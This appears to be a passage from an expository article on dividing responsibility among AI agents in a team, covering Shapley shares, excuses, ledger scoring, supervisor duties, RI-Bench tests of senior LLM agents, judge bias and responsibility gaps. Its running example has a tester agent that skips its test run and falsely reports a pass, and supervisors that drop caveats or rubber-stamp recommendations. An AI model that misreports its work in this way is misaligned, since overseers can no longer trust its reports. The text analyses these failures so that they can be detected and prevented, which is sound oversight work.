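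Shares can also differ when degrees are equal. Suppose a release stops only if the reviewer and at least one of two testers object, and all three neglect their duty to object. Each has a degree of 1/2, because one other agent would also have had to object. The Shapley shares are 2/3 for the reviewer and 1/6 for each tester, because the release could not be stopped without the reviewer, while either tester could replace the other. Baier and colleagues use an example with the same structure to argue for their measure.

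The weakness of shares is that they depend on which agents the company includes. The coder could have prevented the faulty release by writing a correct patch, and the releaser by refusing to publish. Including these two lowers the shares of the tester and reviewer but leaves their degrees unchanged. If either the tester or the reviewer could have stopped the release alone, each one's share falls from 1/2 to 1/4. If both had to object, each one's share falls from 1/2 to 1/12, because the coder and releaser could each have prevented the release alone.

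Shares also change with the number of agents involved. In an 11–0 election, each voter has a share of 1/11, and in a 6–5 election, each majority voter has 1/6. For a 7–4 result, Baier and colleagues give 1/4, but seven equal shares that sum to one must be 1/7 each. Baier and colleagues warn against comparing shares across different events or models, so a supervisor comparing the tester's part in two incidents should use degrees instead.

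The shares sum to one only if the agents together could have prevented the outcome and it was not certain to be avoided anyway. If even the whole team could not have prevented it, every agent's share is zero, which is one form of responsibility gap.

### Groups, timing and what agents knew

The Shapley calculation starts with groups because sometimes only a group could have changed the outcome. If both the tester and the reviewer must object to stop a release, they are responsible as a pair, although neither could have stopped it alone. Baier and colleagues note that Friedenberg and Halpern's *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) had already used a Shapley-like value to allocate responsibility. When the company decides what to fix, the finding about the pair is more useful than two shares of 1/2 because it shows that improving only one agent would not have been enough.

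Agents in a team also act at different times and with different information. Baier and colleagues represent this with a game tree, which branches at each decision. If an agent cannot tell two points in the tree apart, it must make the same choice at both. They then define three kinds of group responsibility, each for the smallest groups that qualify:

- **Forward responsibility:** before the work starts, the group has a plan that is certain to avoid the outcome.
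- **Strategic responsibility:** at some point in the actual run, the group could have guaranteed a different outcome, given what its members knew.
- **Causal responsibility:** the group would have avoided the outcome by acting differently while everyone else kept to their strategies, whether or not the group knew this.

The shares in the table use causal responsibility, which Baier and colleagues prove equivalent to a but-for test for groups.

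The coder can be causally responsible for the failure without being strategically responsible. Suppose either check could stop the release, the coder has to deliver a patch, and the releaser has to publish any patch that nobody objects to. The coder is causally responsible because a correct patch would have avoided the failure. But if nothing it knew pointed to the fault, none of its choices was certain to avoid the failure, so it is not strategically responsible. The tester and reviewer are strategically responsible because running the suite or opening the report would have revealed the problem. The coder, tester and reviewer each have a causal share of 1/3, while the tester and reviewer each have a strategic share of 1/2.

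Earlier agents can also influence later ones. Baier and colleagues imagine four bystanders who arrive one after another at an accident with three victims, each of whom needs a separate helper. The first bystander helps and the others do not, so at least one victim dies. If the other three would have refused whatever anyone else did, each of them has a causal share of 1/3. But if the fourth would have helped had the third done so, the third could have saved everyone by setting an example. The third's share then rises to 2/3, and the second and fourth have 1/6 each.

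By the same reasoning, the tester could bear some causal responsibility even when the reviewer decides alone. If the message "3 tests failed" would have prompted the reviewer to open the report, an honest tester would have stopped the release. The tester's share therefore depends on how the reviewer would have reacted to a message it never received.

Baier and colleagues also assume that the members of a group share what they know. If the tester and reviewer had no way to contact each other, this assumption can overstate what they could have achieved together. The failure may then be partly due to the team's design.

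### Omissions and excuses

An agent may have been able to prevent an outcome but had no good reason at the time to choose differently. *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2024) separates the ability to prevent an outcome from the reason to do so. A supervisor can apply the paper's model to omissions by listing "do nothing" among the actions an agent can choose.

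An agent has passive responsibility for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the agent could have prevented it by following another strategy, with everyone else's strategies unchanged. Parker and colleagues compare this to a courtroom in which the accuser names a strategy that would have prevented the outcome, and the agent may respond with an excuse.

A weak excuse is a set of strategies the other agents might have followed under which the agent's actual choice would have done better than the accuser's alternative. An agent has inexcusable passive responsibility if the accuser can name an alternative that would have prevented the outcome and for which no weak excuse exists. Such an alternative would never have done worse than the actual choice, whatever the other agents did.

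Suppose the tester has time to test only one of two patches, and nothing indicates which is faulty. It tests patch A, and patch B turns out to be faulty. The tester is passively responsible, because testing B would have prevented the failure. But if the coder had put the fault in A instead, testing A would have been the better choice, so the tester has an excuse.

In the original example, the tester had one patch, a working server and enough time. If running the test suite could not have interfered with anything else the company wanted, skipping it would never have led to a better outcome, so the tester would have no excuse for leaving the patch untested.

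Parker and colleagues also consider agents with several goals, such as a cleaning robot that can water the plants or empty the bins, but not both. If it does neither, an accuser can hold it responsible for either unfinished job, but not for both together, because no available strategy would have finished both. The same applies to a tester that had only forty-five minutes and skipped two thirty-minute test suites.

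The main problem with weak excuses is that they are easy to find, because the definition ignores probability and one far-fetched possibility is enough. Suppose the company also wants its server to stay up, and another agent might have started a job that would crash the server if the suite was running. The tester could then excuse itself for skipping the run, even if no agent had ever started such a job.

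Parker and colleagues consider a strong excuse, which applies only if the agent's choice could have done better by at least as much as it did worse. They mostly reject it because it can lead to circular judgements, in which an agent should have preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. A supervisor with good records could instead ask how likely the excusing circumstances were.

Passive responsibility also fails when causes are redundant. If both agents must object to stop the release and neither does, neither could have prevented it alone, so neither is passively responsible and no one asks whether either had an excuse. The ledger still shows two missed duties. Parker and colleagues also point out that attributing responsibility requires full knowledge of every agent's strategy, including what it would have done in situations that never occurred.

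### Responsibility scores from an event ledger

In *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, Alqithami (2025) tries to infer influence while the team is running, using a record of events. The system's ledger records actions, not duties. Each entry contains the time, the agent, fingerprints of what the agent observed and did, and its reward.

The system draws an arrow from one event to a later one if a Granger test suggests that the earlier event helps predict the later one. It then scores each agent by the paths that lead from its actions to a harmful event e:

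score(i, e) = Σ 0.8^length for agent i's paths / Σ 0.8^length for all agents' paths

Suppose one path of length 1 leads from agent A to the event, and one path of length 3 leads from agent B. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.512. Normalizing these to sum to one gives A a score of about 0.61 and B about 0.39. Alqithami also defines a Shapley-style rule, but the system's scoring procedure and proofs use the path rule.

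Prediction is weaker evidence than causation, because two events may follow from a common cause. The path rule also handles omissions badly. An agent with no recorded action leading to the event scores zero, so a tester that skipped its run without reporting it could escape responsibility unless the company logs missed deadlines as events.

When a separate detector finds a sustained rise in rule-breaking, the system intervenes against the agents with the highest scores. It can reduce their rewards, add a component that blocks forbidden actions, or weaken the links between agents that seem to be colluding.

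Alqithami tested the system in two simulated games. In one, agents requested parts of a limited resource, and taking too much counted as a violation. In the other, they contributed to a common fund, and contributing too little was the violation. The agents learned by trial and error and were not language models. The main experiment covered teams of 10, 50 and 100 agents, with up to 10% of them set to misbehave from step 200 of 2,000. Varying these and other settings, such as penalty size and how much agents could observe, produced 324 combinations. Each of nine systems was run 30 times per combination, for a total of 87,480 runs.

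The full system had a lower violation rate than ordinary learning agents in 96% of the combinations, with a median relative reduction of 11.9%. Total reward hardly changed. In combinations with misbehaving agents, the median delay before detection was 71 steps, although another passage in the paper gives 9.

In one standard setting of the resource game, with 50 agents and none set to misbehave, the results were:

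| System | Violation rate | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning agents | 0.754 | 2.449 |
| Full system | 0.626 | 2.475 |
| Full system without attribution | 0.754 | 2.449 |
| Reward penalties only | 0.754 | 2.449 |
| Blocking component only | 0.627 | 2.475 |
| Fixed limit on every agent | 0 | 2.600 |

The blocking component produced almost all of the improvement, and the reward penalties had no visible effect. Attribution seems to have helped by selecting which agents to block. But a fixed limit on every agent eliminated violations by design, and it produced a higher reward without assigning responsibility to any agent. A company that already knows which actions to forbid would do better to forbid them directly.

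When 10% of agents misbehaved, the agent with the highest score was a culprit 97% of the time, excluding cases with no score. This is good evidence that the scores can identify a culprit in these games, but it does not show that they divide responsibility correctly among several culprits, because the test had no correct division to compare them with.

The system's advantage also shrank in larger teams. With 500 agents and none set to misbehave, it reduced violations by only 1.5%. The simulations used an ordinary event log, so they did not test the proposed cryptographic protections. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025), the earlier conference version, claimed a significant reduction in inequality, but the effects were mixed in the later experiments.

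### The cost of finding out what would have happened

Degrees of responsibility, shares and excuses all depend on what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. In an election, the counting rule determines this, but nobody has an equation for how the reviewer in a team of language-model agents would respond to a different report. Baier and colleagues prove that the time a computer needs to check whether a group is responsible grows only moderately with the size of the game tree. However, a language model could write so many different messages that nobody can draw the full tree.

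The company can instead correct an agent's conduct and re-run the work. Because agents vary from run to run, it has to repeat each re-run many times and estimate how often the correction prevents the failure. These invented figures show how that might look:

| Agents whose conduct the company corrects | Re-runs in which the release stops |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Tester only | 70% |
| Reviewer only | 90% |
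| Both | 98% |

The tester's Shapley share is the average effect of correcting it first and correcting it after the reviewer. Correcting it first raises the rate at which re-runs stop the release by 60 percentage points, and correcting it after the reviewer raises the rate by 8, so its share is 0.34. The reviewer's share is 0.54. The two shares sum to 0.88 rather than 1 because some re-runs stopped the release with neither agent corrected, and others failed to stop it with both corrected.

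With 100 re-runs of each combination, 400 in total, each share has a margin of error of about ±0.06. With only ten of each, the margin is about ±0.20, which is as large as the difference between the two shares. The number of re-runs also grows rapidly with the number of agents. At the higher precision, four workers have 16 combinations and need 1,600 re-runs, while ten workers have 1,024 combinations and need 102,400. Sampling only some of the combinations requires fewer re-runs but adds error.

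More repetitions do not remove every source of error. The company has to decide what a diligent tester would have written, and the reviewer may react differently to "3 tests failed" than to a long technical log. The model or the server may have changed since the original run. Chen and colleagues re-ran failed work and found that a correction can improve the next few steps even if the task still fails.

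A company can avoid much of this work by enforcing the important dependencies with ordinary software. If the release software rejects any patch that lacks a passing run on the test server, nobody has to estimate how a reviewer would have reacted to an honest report. The company can run the test suite once on the faulty patch. When the tests fail, the company knows that the software would have blocked the release.

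## When the supervisor neglects its own duties

That afternoon the supervisor received four messages, checked none of them and let the release go ahead. If the release software had rejected untested patches, it would also have protected customers from the supervisor's neglect.

Whether this was dereliction depends on what the company had asked for. The role of supervisor brings a general duty to check work, but a general duty has no deadline and no agreed evidence of completion. The company should therefore give the supervisor its own rows in the obligation ledger:

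| Duty | For the untested patch | Evidence that the supervisor met it |
|---|---|---|
| Assign clearly | Give each task one holder, a condition and a deadline | The 13:00 assignments |
| Check | Search the test server's log before the review starts | The server's record of that search |
| Weigh reports | Give little weight to a claimed pass with no test output | A decision that responds to the evidence |
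| Pass on caveats | Tell the company about any tests that did not run | The workers' reports, compared with the supervisor's summary |
| Take back or reassign failed work | Run the suite itself or find another tester | A new row with a new holder |

The supervisor met the first duty but did nothing about the second. Like the workers, it should not be able to mark its own rows "met", so the company's software should update those rows from records the supervisor cannot edit.

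### A formal supervising duty

*A Logic of Agent Organizations* (Dignum and Dignum, 2012) defines the duty to take back failed work. In its example, a project leader gives a programmer a module to write, and the programmer falls ill. The leader must then give the module to someone else or write it personally. The duty belongs to the role, so a new project leader would inherit it.

They write the supervising duty as

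SD = (I_Z H_VU φ ∧ ◇(H_VU φ ∧ X ¬φ)) → I_Z φ

The symbols have these meanings:

- **φ** is the result the organisation wants. Here, the full suite has run on the patch.
- **Z** is the supervising role, **V** is the agent doing the work, and **U** is the role that agent plays. Here they are the supervisor, tester-01 and the role of tester.
- **H_VU φ** means that V, acting in role U, attempts to achieve φ.
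- **I_Z φ** means that Z has the initiative for φ. An agent in that role will eventually attempt φ or attempt to put another role in charge of it.
- **◇** means "eventually, whatever happens", and **X ¬φ** means that φ does not hold in the next state.

If the supervisor is in charge of getting the tester to attempt the run and that attempt fails, the supervisor becomes directly in charge of the run. A supervisor that discovered the missing run at 13:50 could have started the suite at once and had a result by about 14:10.

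Read literally, though, the formula applies only after a failed attempt, and this tester never made one. Dignum and Dignum even assume that an attempt fails only when another agent interferes. The word "eventually" is also a problem, because a supervisor that takes the test back at 17:00 satisfies the formula even though customers already have the patch.

The formula also cannot represent a negligent supervisor, because having the initiative means that the agent *will* act. Dignum and Dignum note that in a richer model the agent would be *obliged* to act. A company could fix all three problems by requiring the supervisor to start the suite or name a new holder within five minutes after the tester's row becomes "violated" or the supervisor finds the report false.

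### Testing whether senior agents do their job

A supervisor can open every report and still use the reports badly. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with RI-Bench ("RI" stands for role integrity). An agent plays a senior role in a human institution, reads case files from its subordinates, and writes a decision or report. The researchers prepare the files so that an agent that does its duty properly should produce a different result from one that takes the easy route.

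They test three duties:

- **Weighing.** An area chair at the machine-learning conference ICLR reads a paper, four reviews and the authors' reply, and recommends acceptance or rejection. A program chair then makes the final decision. In the critical condition, three vague reviews argue against the conference's historical decision and one detailed review argues for it. The test measures how often the final decision follows the vague majority.
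- **Verifying.** A judge rules on a US Supreme Court case. One side's argument contains a false statement about the case's history, usually about what the lower court decided, while the case record is correct. The test measures how often the ruling repeats the false statement as fact.
- **Relaying.** The chair of a UK parliamentary committee writes a report from witness evidence. Two witnesses each make a claim with two stated limitations, such as a small sample or a short time period. The test measures how often the report cites a claim without either limitation.

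The researchers ran eight models through 12,392 episodes. The "plain" prompt in the table gave only the role and the task, while the "duties" prompt also listed what the role required:

| Model | Follows vague majority: plain / duties | Repeats false statement: plain / duties | Drops both limitations: plain / duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% / 19% | 2% / 1% | 20% / 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% / 25% | 0% / 0% | 34% / 25% |
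| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47% / 30% | 1% / 0% | 44% / 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50% / 36% | 3% / 0% | 45% / 33% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71% / 33% | 5% / 6% | 57% / 34% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43% / 23% | 7% / 7% | 65% / 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% / 27% | 4% / 4% | 60% / 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38% / 29% | 2% / 3% | 48% / 29% |
| All eight | 48% / 28% | 3% / 3% | 47% / 33% |

In a typical episode, the senior agent opened every file, so the file-access check that caught the reviewer would not have flagged most of these agents.

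General capability was a poor predictor of the results. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight models on an index of general capability but last in average score across the three duties under the plain prompt. A company should therefore test how well a model supervises before making it a supervisor.

### Following a majority is not always neglect

The figures for the vague majority overstate the reviews' influence, because a chair may agree with three vague reviewers after reading the paper and reaching the same conclusion itself. To allow for this, Xie and colleagues also gave each model the paper without any reviews. On average, the models disagreed with the historical decision in 31% of these cases. A chair that ignored the reviews would therefore appear to follow the majority 31% of the time, so only the remaining 17 percentage points suggest that the reviews influenced its decision.

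This pull varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5 sided with the vague majority in 20% of cases, but it disagreed with the historical decision just as often when it saw only the paper, so the reviews had no net effect. For GLM-5.3, the rate rose from 25% with only the paper to 71% with the reviews. With the duties prompt, the average increase across models disappeared, although GLM-5.3 still showed a 9-point increase.

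Other controls help to explain the pull, because the critical condition changed the reviewers' scores, their opinions and the amount of detail all at once:

- Removing every numerical score lowered majority following by only 3 points, so the chairs were responding mainly to the text.
- With two detailed reviews against two vague ones, chairs sided with the detailed reviews more often than their reading of the paper alone would predict.
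- In a smaller test with four models and 30 papers, chairs followed a vague majority of 2 to 1 in 28% of cases, 3 to 1 in 53% and 4 to 1 in 62%.

The chairs could evidently recognise a detailed argument, but larger majorities increasingly outweighed it.

The historical decisions are an imperfect reference, because a conference can accept a weak paper or reject a good one. The detailed dissenter may also be wrong. In a pilot check of four papers, two human experts found the dissenter's individual points accurate more often than those of one majority reviewer. Yet one expert judged the majority side better supported overall on all four papers, and the other did so on three. The test therefore measures how reviews sway a chair, but not how often the chair made the wrong decision.

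### Errors corrected in silence and caveats lost

Judges repeated the planted false statement in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%). This is encouraging for duties that a supervisor can check against a record, such as the tester's. But the models may have remembered these public cases instead of checking the files, and a supervisor can't rely on memory to know whether a new patch passed its tests.

Most rulings stated the correct fact without mentioning that one side had got it wrong. Only 9% named the error and rejected it under the plain prompt, compared with 25% when the prompt listed the judge's duties. A supervisor that silently corrects a false report protects the result but leaves no record that the report was false, so the company may keep using the same tester.

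Limitations that the supervisor leaves out are a greater concern because the final report gives no sign of them. Suppose the tester had run most of the suite and reported, "All tests passed, but I skipped the database tests." If the supervisor tells the company only that "all tests passed," it omits something the company needs to know.

The rates for lost limitations are uncertain, however. On a sample of reports, three human annotators' estimates of the share of cited claims that had lost both limitations ranged from 14% to 85%. The rates are more useful for comparing models and prompts under one reading of the rules than for measuring how often supervisors drop limitations.

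Listing the duties helped with most of the failures, but it also made chairs less likely to agree with the majority when the majority's reviews were the detailed ones. In those cases, chairs agreed 99% of the time with the plain prompt and 91% with the duties prompt. Some of the improvement when the majority's reviews were vague may therefore come from a general reluctance to agree.

Xie and colleagues did not run the same tasks without a hierarchy, so their results cannot show that seniority causes these failures. Their senior agents also couldn't question a subordinate. A real supervisor that notices the tester's output is missing could ask for it, which might prevent some mistakes.

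### A supervisor that intervenes selectively

Checking every step with a language model is expensive. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, reduce the cost with SupervisorAgent, which uses ordinary software to decide when a model should look at a worker's latest step. On the GAIA benchmark, the software calls the model in any of these cases:

- A worker has sent its final report to the agent that manages it.
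- A tool or a piece of code has returned an error.
- The worker has reached its eighth step, or a multiple of eight.
- The worker's last five tool calls were identical.
- The latest result is longer than 3,000 characters.

The model then chooses from the responses available for that case. It can approve the step, add a hint, replace the result with a corrected or shorter version, or send another agent to verify a fact. In one example, a worker searching a company's blog kept paging down through 82 pages. SupervisorAgent told it to search for the date instead, and the team found the answer.

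With GPT-4.1, SupervisorAgent lowered average token use on GAIA by 29.68%, counting its own tokens, and the success rate stayed at 50.91%. The average task took 37% longer, increasing from 234 to 321 seconds.

Shortening long results accounts for much of both the saving and the delay. Without it, the saving fell to about 16%, but the delay almost vanished. Shortening is also where the supervisor can do the most damage. Lin and colleagues warn that the model may omit or invent details when it condenses very long results, some of which exceeded 200,000 characters. The worker then sees only the condensed version. A supervisor should keep the original and link to it so that lost details are recoverable.

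SupervisorAgent's hints sometimes fail to stop a worker from repeating itself, so Lin and colleagues limit it to two such hints per sub-task. Weaker models make more basic errors and trigger it more often, which reduces the savings. Stronger models can make subtle mistakes that trigger it too rarely.

A skipped test run would trigger nothing, because it produces no error, repetition or long result. The tester's final report would trigger the model, but only to condense the report. The design would work better for neglected duties if it had triggers based on the ledger, such as when a claim of completion has no matching run on the test server.

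### Who checks the checker?

If the supervisor can neglect its duties, the company might add a second supervisor to check the first. But the second can also neglect its duties, which seems to call for a third, and so on, in what philosophers call a regress.

An extra supervisor helps only to the extent that it catches what earlier ones missed. Suppose each of two supervisors misses 10% of neglected duties. If their misses are independent, only 1% of neglected duties get past both. But if the second also misses 90% of the cases that the first missed, 9% get past both, so paying for a second supervisor reduces the share missed only from 10% to 9%.

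RI-Bench suggests that a second tier of supervision can be close to useless. The program chair had the paper, all the reviews and the area chair's recommendation. When the majority was vague, it repeated the recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. Even when the prompt told it to override recommendations that merely counted votes, it disagreed in only 48 of 939 cases. Two chairs can legitimately reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, but the program chair corrected very little.

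The company can stop the regress by other means:

| Method | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Checks and reassignments that leave a record | Cannot judge whether the supervisor weighed reports well |
| Random human audits | Weighing and caveats | Miss most individual cases |
| Peers checking each other | Caveats that a worker knows it included | One false claim can mislead all of them |
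| Independent models | Reading every decision and summary | Different models still share some errors |

Fixed rules enforced by ordinary software are the cleanest way to avoid needing another supervisor to check each supervisor, because such software does not skip a rule to save effort. Engineers can test the rule before they rely on it, for example by submitting an untested patch and confirming that the software blocks it. Someone still has to write the rule correctly and control who can change it.

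A human auditor can compare the supervisor's summary with the reports behind it. But auditing a 10% sample would miss nine in ten individual failures, and human overseers can also become overloaded. Auditors also need precise questions, as the disagreement among RI-Bench's annotators shows. Xie and colleagues tried replacing broad labels with factual questions, such as whether the report kept each limitation. In a small pilot, two new annotators agreed on 9 of 12 witness claims, so some disagreement remained.

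With peer checking, workers check their supervisor's work, instead of a second supervisor doing so. The supervisor could send each worker the part of its summary that concerns that worker's job. An honest tester would notice that the summary had dropped its caveat about the database tests, but a dishonest one would have no reason to correct "all tests passed". Peers can also all make the same mistake. Xie and colleagues cite an experiment by Yibo Hu and Jiaming Qu in which false cues from peers led a voting panel of models to flag every harmless item as unsafe.

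### Do related models make the same mistakes?

*Hidden Clones* (2026) measured how often models fail together, using 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 across families, where 1 means the models succeed and fail on exactly the same questions. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters. Choosing a checker from another family therefore helps, but much less than one would expect from the number of models.

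*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives more encouraging results on a task closer to supervision. Models judged whether agents' work met a list of requirements, and one common error was to accept partial evidence as proof that the agent had met a whole requirement. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Because these models come from three different companies, the low overlap supports using a checker from another company, but the comparison does not show how much more the errors of two models from one family would overlap.

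A judge model can favour answers from its own model family, which is a separate problem from sharing that family's errors. It might also rate those answers highly because they really are better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier research showing that simple comparisons can confuse quality with bias. Several 2026 studies therefore compare a judge's ratings with those of outside judges on the same answers.

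There is fairly strong evidence that models favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so anonymous reports are a weak safeguard. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also found self-preference in every text-and-image judge it tested.

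The evidence on *relatives* is mixed:

- In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, 9 of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models showed a preference for the relative.
- In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge and a LLaMA judge slightly favoured smaller models from their own families, by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points. A Qwen judge was harsher on its relatives, by 2.8 points.
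- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference in three model families after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions and the quality of the answers.
- *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own family.

These studies mostly compare ratings of written answers. They do not test whether a supervisor overlooks a neglected duty because the tester runs on a related model, so this risk is plausible but unmeasured. Using the same model as both supervisor and tester is harder to defend, because there is evidence that models rate their own answers more favorably.

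For the untested patch, a sensible arrangement would use fixed rules to check whether the tests ran and whether the reviewer had access to the report. A model from another maker would compare the supervisor's summary with the workers' reports, and a person would audit a random sample of that model's verdicts. The model should reach its own verdict from the logs before it sees the supervisor's, because the program chairs in RI-Bench who started with a recommendation almost always repeated it. RI-Bench did not include program chairs who decided before reading the recommendation, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

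## When no agent is responsible, and which people answer

A team can fail even when every worker does its duty. Suppose the company is moving its customer records to a new system. The supervisor assigns a third of the records to each of three workers and allows each worker up to 600 requests a minute to the old database. All three work at that rate, which makes 1,800 requests a minute. The database can handle only 1,000, so it crashes and customers cannot log in.

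The ledger shows that all three workers followed their instructions. None of them could have prevented the crash alone, because the other two would still have sent the database 1,200 requests a minute. This is a responsibility gap, because the database crashed but no single worker meets the conditions for being responsible.

With only two workers, the same limit produces the opposite problem, diffusion of responsibility, where more than one agent is responsible. Each worker sends 600 requests a minute, and either could have kept the total within 1,000 by sending at most 400. Both are therefore responsible for the crash, and each can blame the other.

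Agents can play a part in an outcome even when there is a gap. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, each of the three workers has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But the company cannot single out one worker, so it has to find someone else who answers for the crash.

### Responsibility voids

The philosophers Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, call such a case a responsibility void, a term they introduced in 2011. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold:

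- **Agency:** the person can act intentionally, plan, and tell right from wrong.
- **Causal contribution:** the person's conduct was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome.
- **Avoidance:** the person had a reasonable alternative with a smaller chance of contributing.

Their simplest example is a missed meeting. Two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Both places were equally likely, so neither friend could have improved the odds by choosing differently, and neither is responsible for missing the other.

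The avoidance condition requires only better odds, not a sure way to prevent the outcome. A worker that sent 300 requests a minute instead of 600 would have been less likely to contribute to the crash. If the workers knew the database's limit, and if they count as agents in the required sense, all three would be responsible, and the case would be one of diffused responsibility rather than a gap. Because the verdict depends on the test, a company has to say which test it is using before it calls a failure a gap.

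Voids may also arise from voting. Suppose three reviewers vote on whether a patch is safe, tested and documented, and the releaser publishes it if every question gets a majority. One reviewer thinks the patch is unsafe, another that it is untested, and the third that it is undocumented. All three oppose the release, but each question passes two to one, so the releaser publishes the patch. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that no member is responsible for a decision that every member opposed.

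In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) consider such conclusions too quick. Any of the three reviewers could have stopped the release by changing one yes to a no, but only by misreporting its opinion on that question. Whether the reviewer is responsible therefore depends on whether a dishonest vote counts as a reasonable alternative.

Another reply is based on how a group's members reason. On this view, no voids arise when members compete, because each asks what it should do for itself. When they cooperate, each asks what the group should do, and whether a void can arise depends on whether the group is unsure about the outside world or about what its own members will do. The two friends were unsure about each other, as are workers that cannot see each other's plans. A supervisor can remove this uncertainty by naming the meeting place, or by giving the three workers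 a shared limit of 1,000 requests.

Braham and van Hees also prove that, for a large class of decision procedures in which no one person can force every outcome, voids can be ruled out only if responsibility can fragment. Responsibility fragments when different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. In their example, a hiring committee splits evenly among Ben and Alice, who both study social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The chair breaks the tie for Ben. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist but not for the hiring of a man, while the member who voted for Charlie is responsible only for the hiring of a man.

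Fragmentation is less of a problem for a team with a ledger, because the company can say that the coder answers for the fault, the tester for the missing test and the reviewer for the approval, without having to find one agent that answers for everything.

### An agent with the final say

Researchers use "responsibility gap" for two problems. In the first, the agent that caused the harm, such as an animal or an AI system, cannot bear responsibility. In the second, the design of a joint decision leaves no single agent responsible. Naumov and Tao (2025) study the second problem in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*.

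They hold an agent responsible for an outcome if, at some point along the way, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. The but-for test is easier to pass, because it keeps the other agents' conduct as it was. Applied to a tester and a reviewer that decide at the same time, the stricter test gives these results:

| Release rule | Responsible if a faulty patch ships | Responsible if the team blocks a good patch |
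|---|---|---|
| The reviewer decides | Reviewer | Reviewer |
| Either can stop the release | Both (diffusion) | Neither (gap) |
| Both must object to stop it | Neither (gap) | Both (diffusion) |

Only sole control by the reviewer avoids a gap in both columns. Naumov and Tao prove a similar result for every yes-or-no decision in which the agents can see what has happened so far. Such a decision has no gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however the process unfolds, there is a point at which one agent could guarantee either answer.

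The agent with this power can be responsible even if it doesn't use it. In one of their examples, a dean can settle a question alone or pass it to a committee of three, which votes in secret. No committee member can force the result, but the dean is responsible for it either way, because the dean could have guaranteed the opposite at the start. A supervisor that hands a release decision to three reviewers is in the same position.

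A rule with gaps can be better than one without. If one reviewer has sole control, a single lapse can let a faulty patch through, whereas under the rule in the second row both agents have to miss it. The gap in that row arises when the team blocks a good patch, which usually causes the company no more than a delay.

The theorem also fails when three outcomes are possible, such as releasing, blocking and postponing. One agent may then be able to prevent any particular outcome but not force any of them, so there is no gap and no dictator.

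Naumov and Tao require that a responsible agent also *knew* how to prevent the outcome. Suppose Alice holds a long straw and a short one, and Bob draws the short one without knowing which is which. He could have avoided it by picking the other straw, but it would be odd to blame him for not doing so. By this test, a releaser that has to choose between two builds of a patch is not responsible for publishing the faulty one if nothing showed which it was.

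Once knowledge matters, dictatorships and gap-free decisions no longer match exactly. A decision has no gaps if every path includes an agent that knows how to force a yes and how to force a no, but some decisions avoid gaps without such an agent. Every gap-free decision does have an agent on each path that knows how to force one answer and can force the other, perhaps without knowing how, but a decision can meet this condition and still have gaps. Giving one agent the final say is therefore not enough if the company withholds the information the agent needs to use it.

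### Being responsible for the gap

In *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, Shi (2023) studies decisions in which agents take turns and see every earlier move. Besides responsibility for failing to prevent an outcome, Shi defines responsibility for *seeing to* it. An agent is responsible in this sense if it could guarantee the outcome from the start, never lost that ability, and made the move that ruled out every alternative.

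Suppose both agents must object to stop a release, and the tester decides first. It raises no objection, so the patch will ship whatever the reviewer does. Neither agent ever had a sure way to stop the release. But the tester could guarantee the release from the start and did so by not objecting, so it is responsible for seeing to it that the patch ships.

Shi proves that, with two agents, the two kinds of responsibility together never leave a gap, as long as the outcome was not certain from the start. The argument has four steps:

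1. One agent made the move that settled the outcome. Call it B, and call the other agent A.
2. If B could guarantee the outcome at every point, B is responsible for seeing to it.
3. If not, there was a point at which B could not guarantee it. With only two agents taking turns, A could then guarantee the opposite.
4. A had a sure way to prevent the outcome and did not use it, so A is responsible for failing to prevent it.

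Step 3 fails with three agents, because two of them may have been able to prevent the outcome only by acting together. Shi's example is the case of Barry Beach, who was serving a 100-year sentence for murder in Montana and asked for clemency in 2014. The governor could grant clemency only if a state board recommended it. Legislators then introduced a bill that would let the governor decide alone. If the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had refused to recommend clemency, Beach would have stayed in prison and nobody would have been responsible:

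- **The governor** would have had no decision to make.
- **The board** could not have guaranteed Beach's release, because the governor might have refused. It would not have seen to his imprisonment either, because at the start the legislature could still have taken the decision away from it.
- **The legislature** could not have guaranteed his release by passing the bill, because the governor might have refused then too.

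The legislature would still have been responsible for the *gap*, because passing the bill would have made the governor responsible for whatever he decided. The board would have been responsible for the gap too, since a recommendation would also have left the decision to the governor. In the end, the state's House of Representatives approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor granted clemency that November.

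A gap can itself have nobody responsible for it, which creates a second-order gap, and so on. Shi proves that in a game with n possible outcomes, no gap remains at order n − 1 or above, so this series always ends. The Montana game has five outcomes, but its series already ends at the second order.

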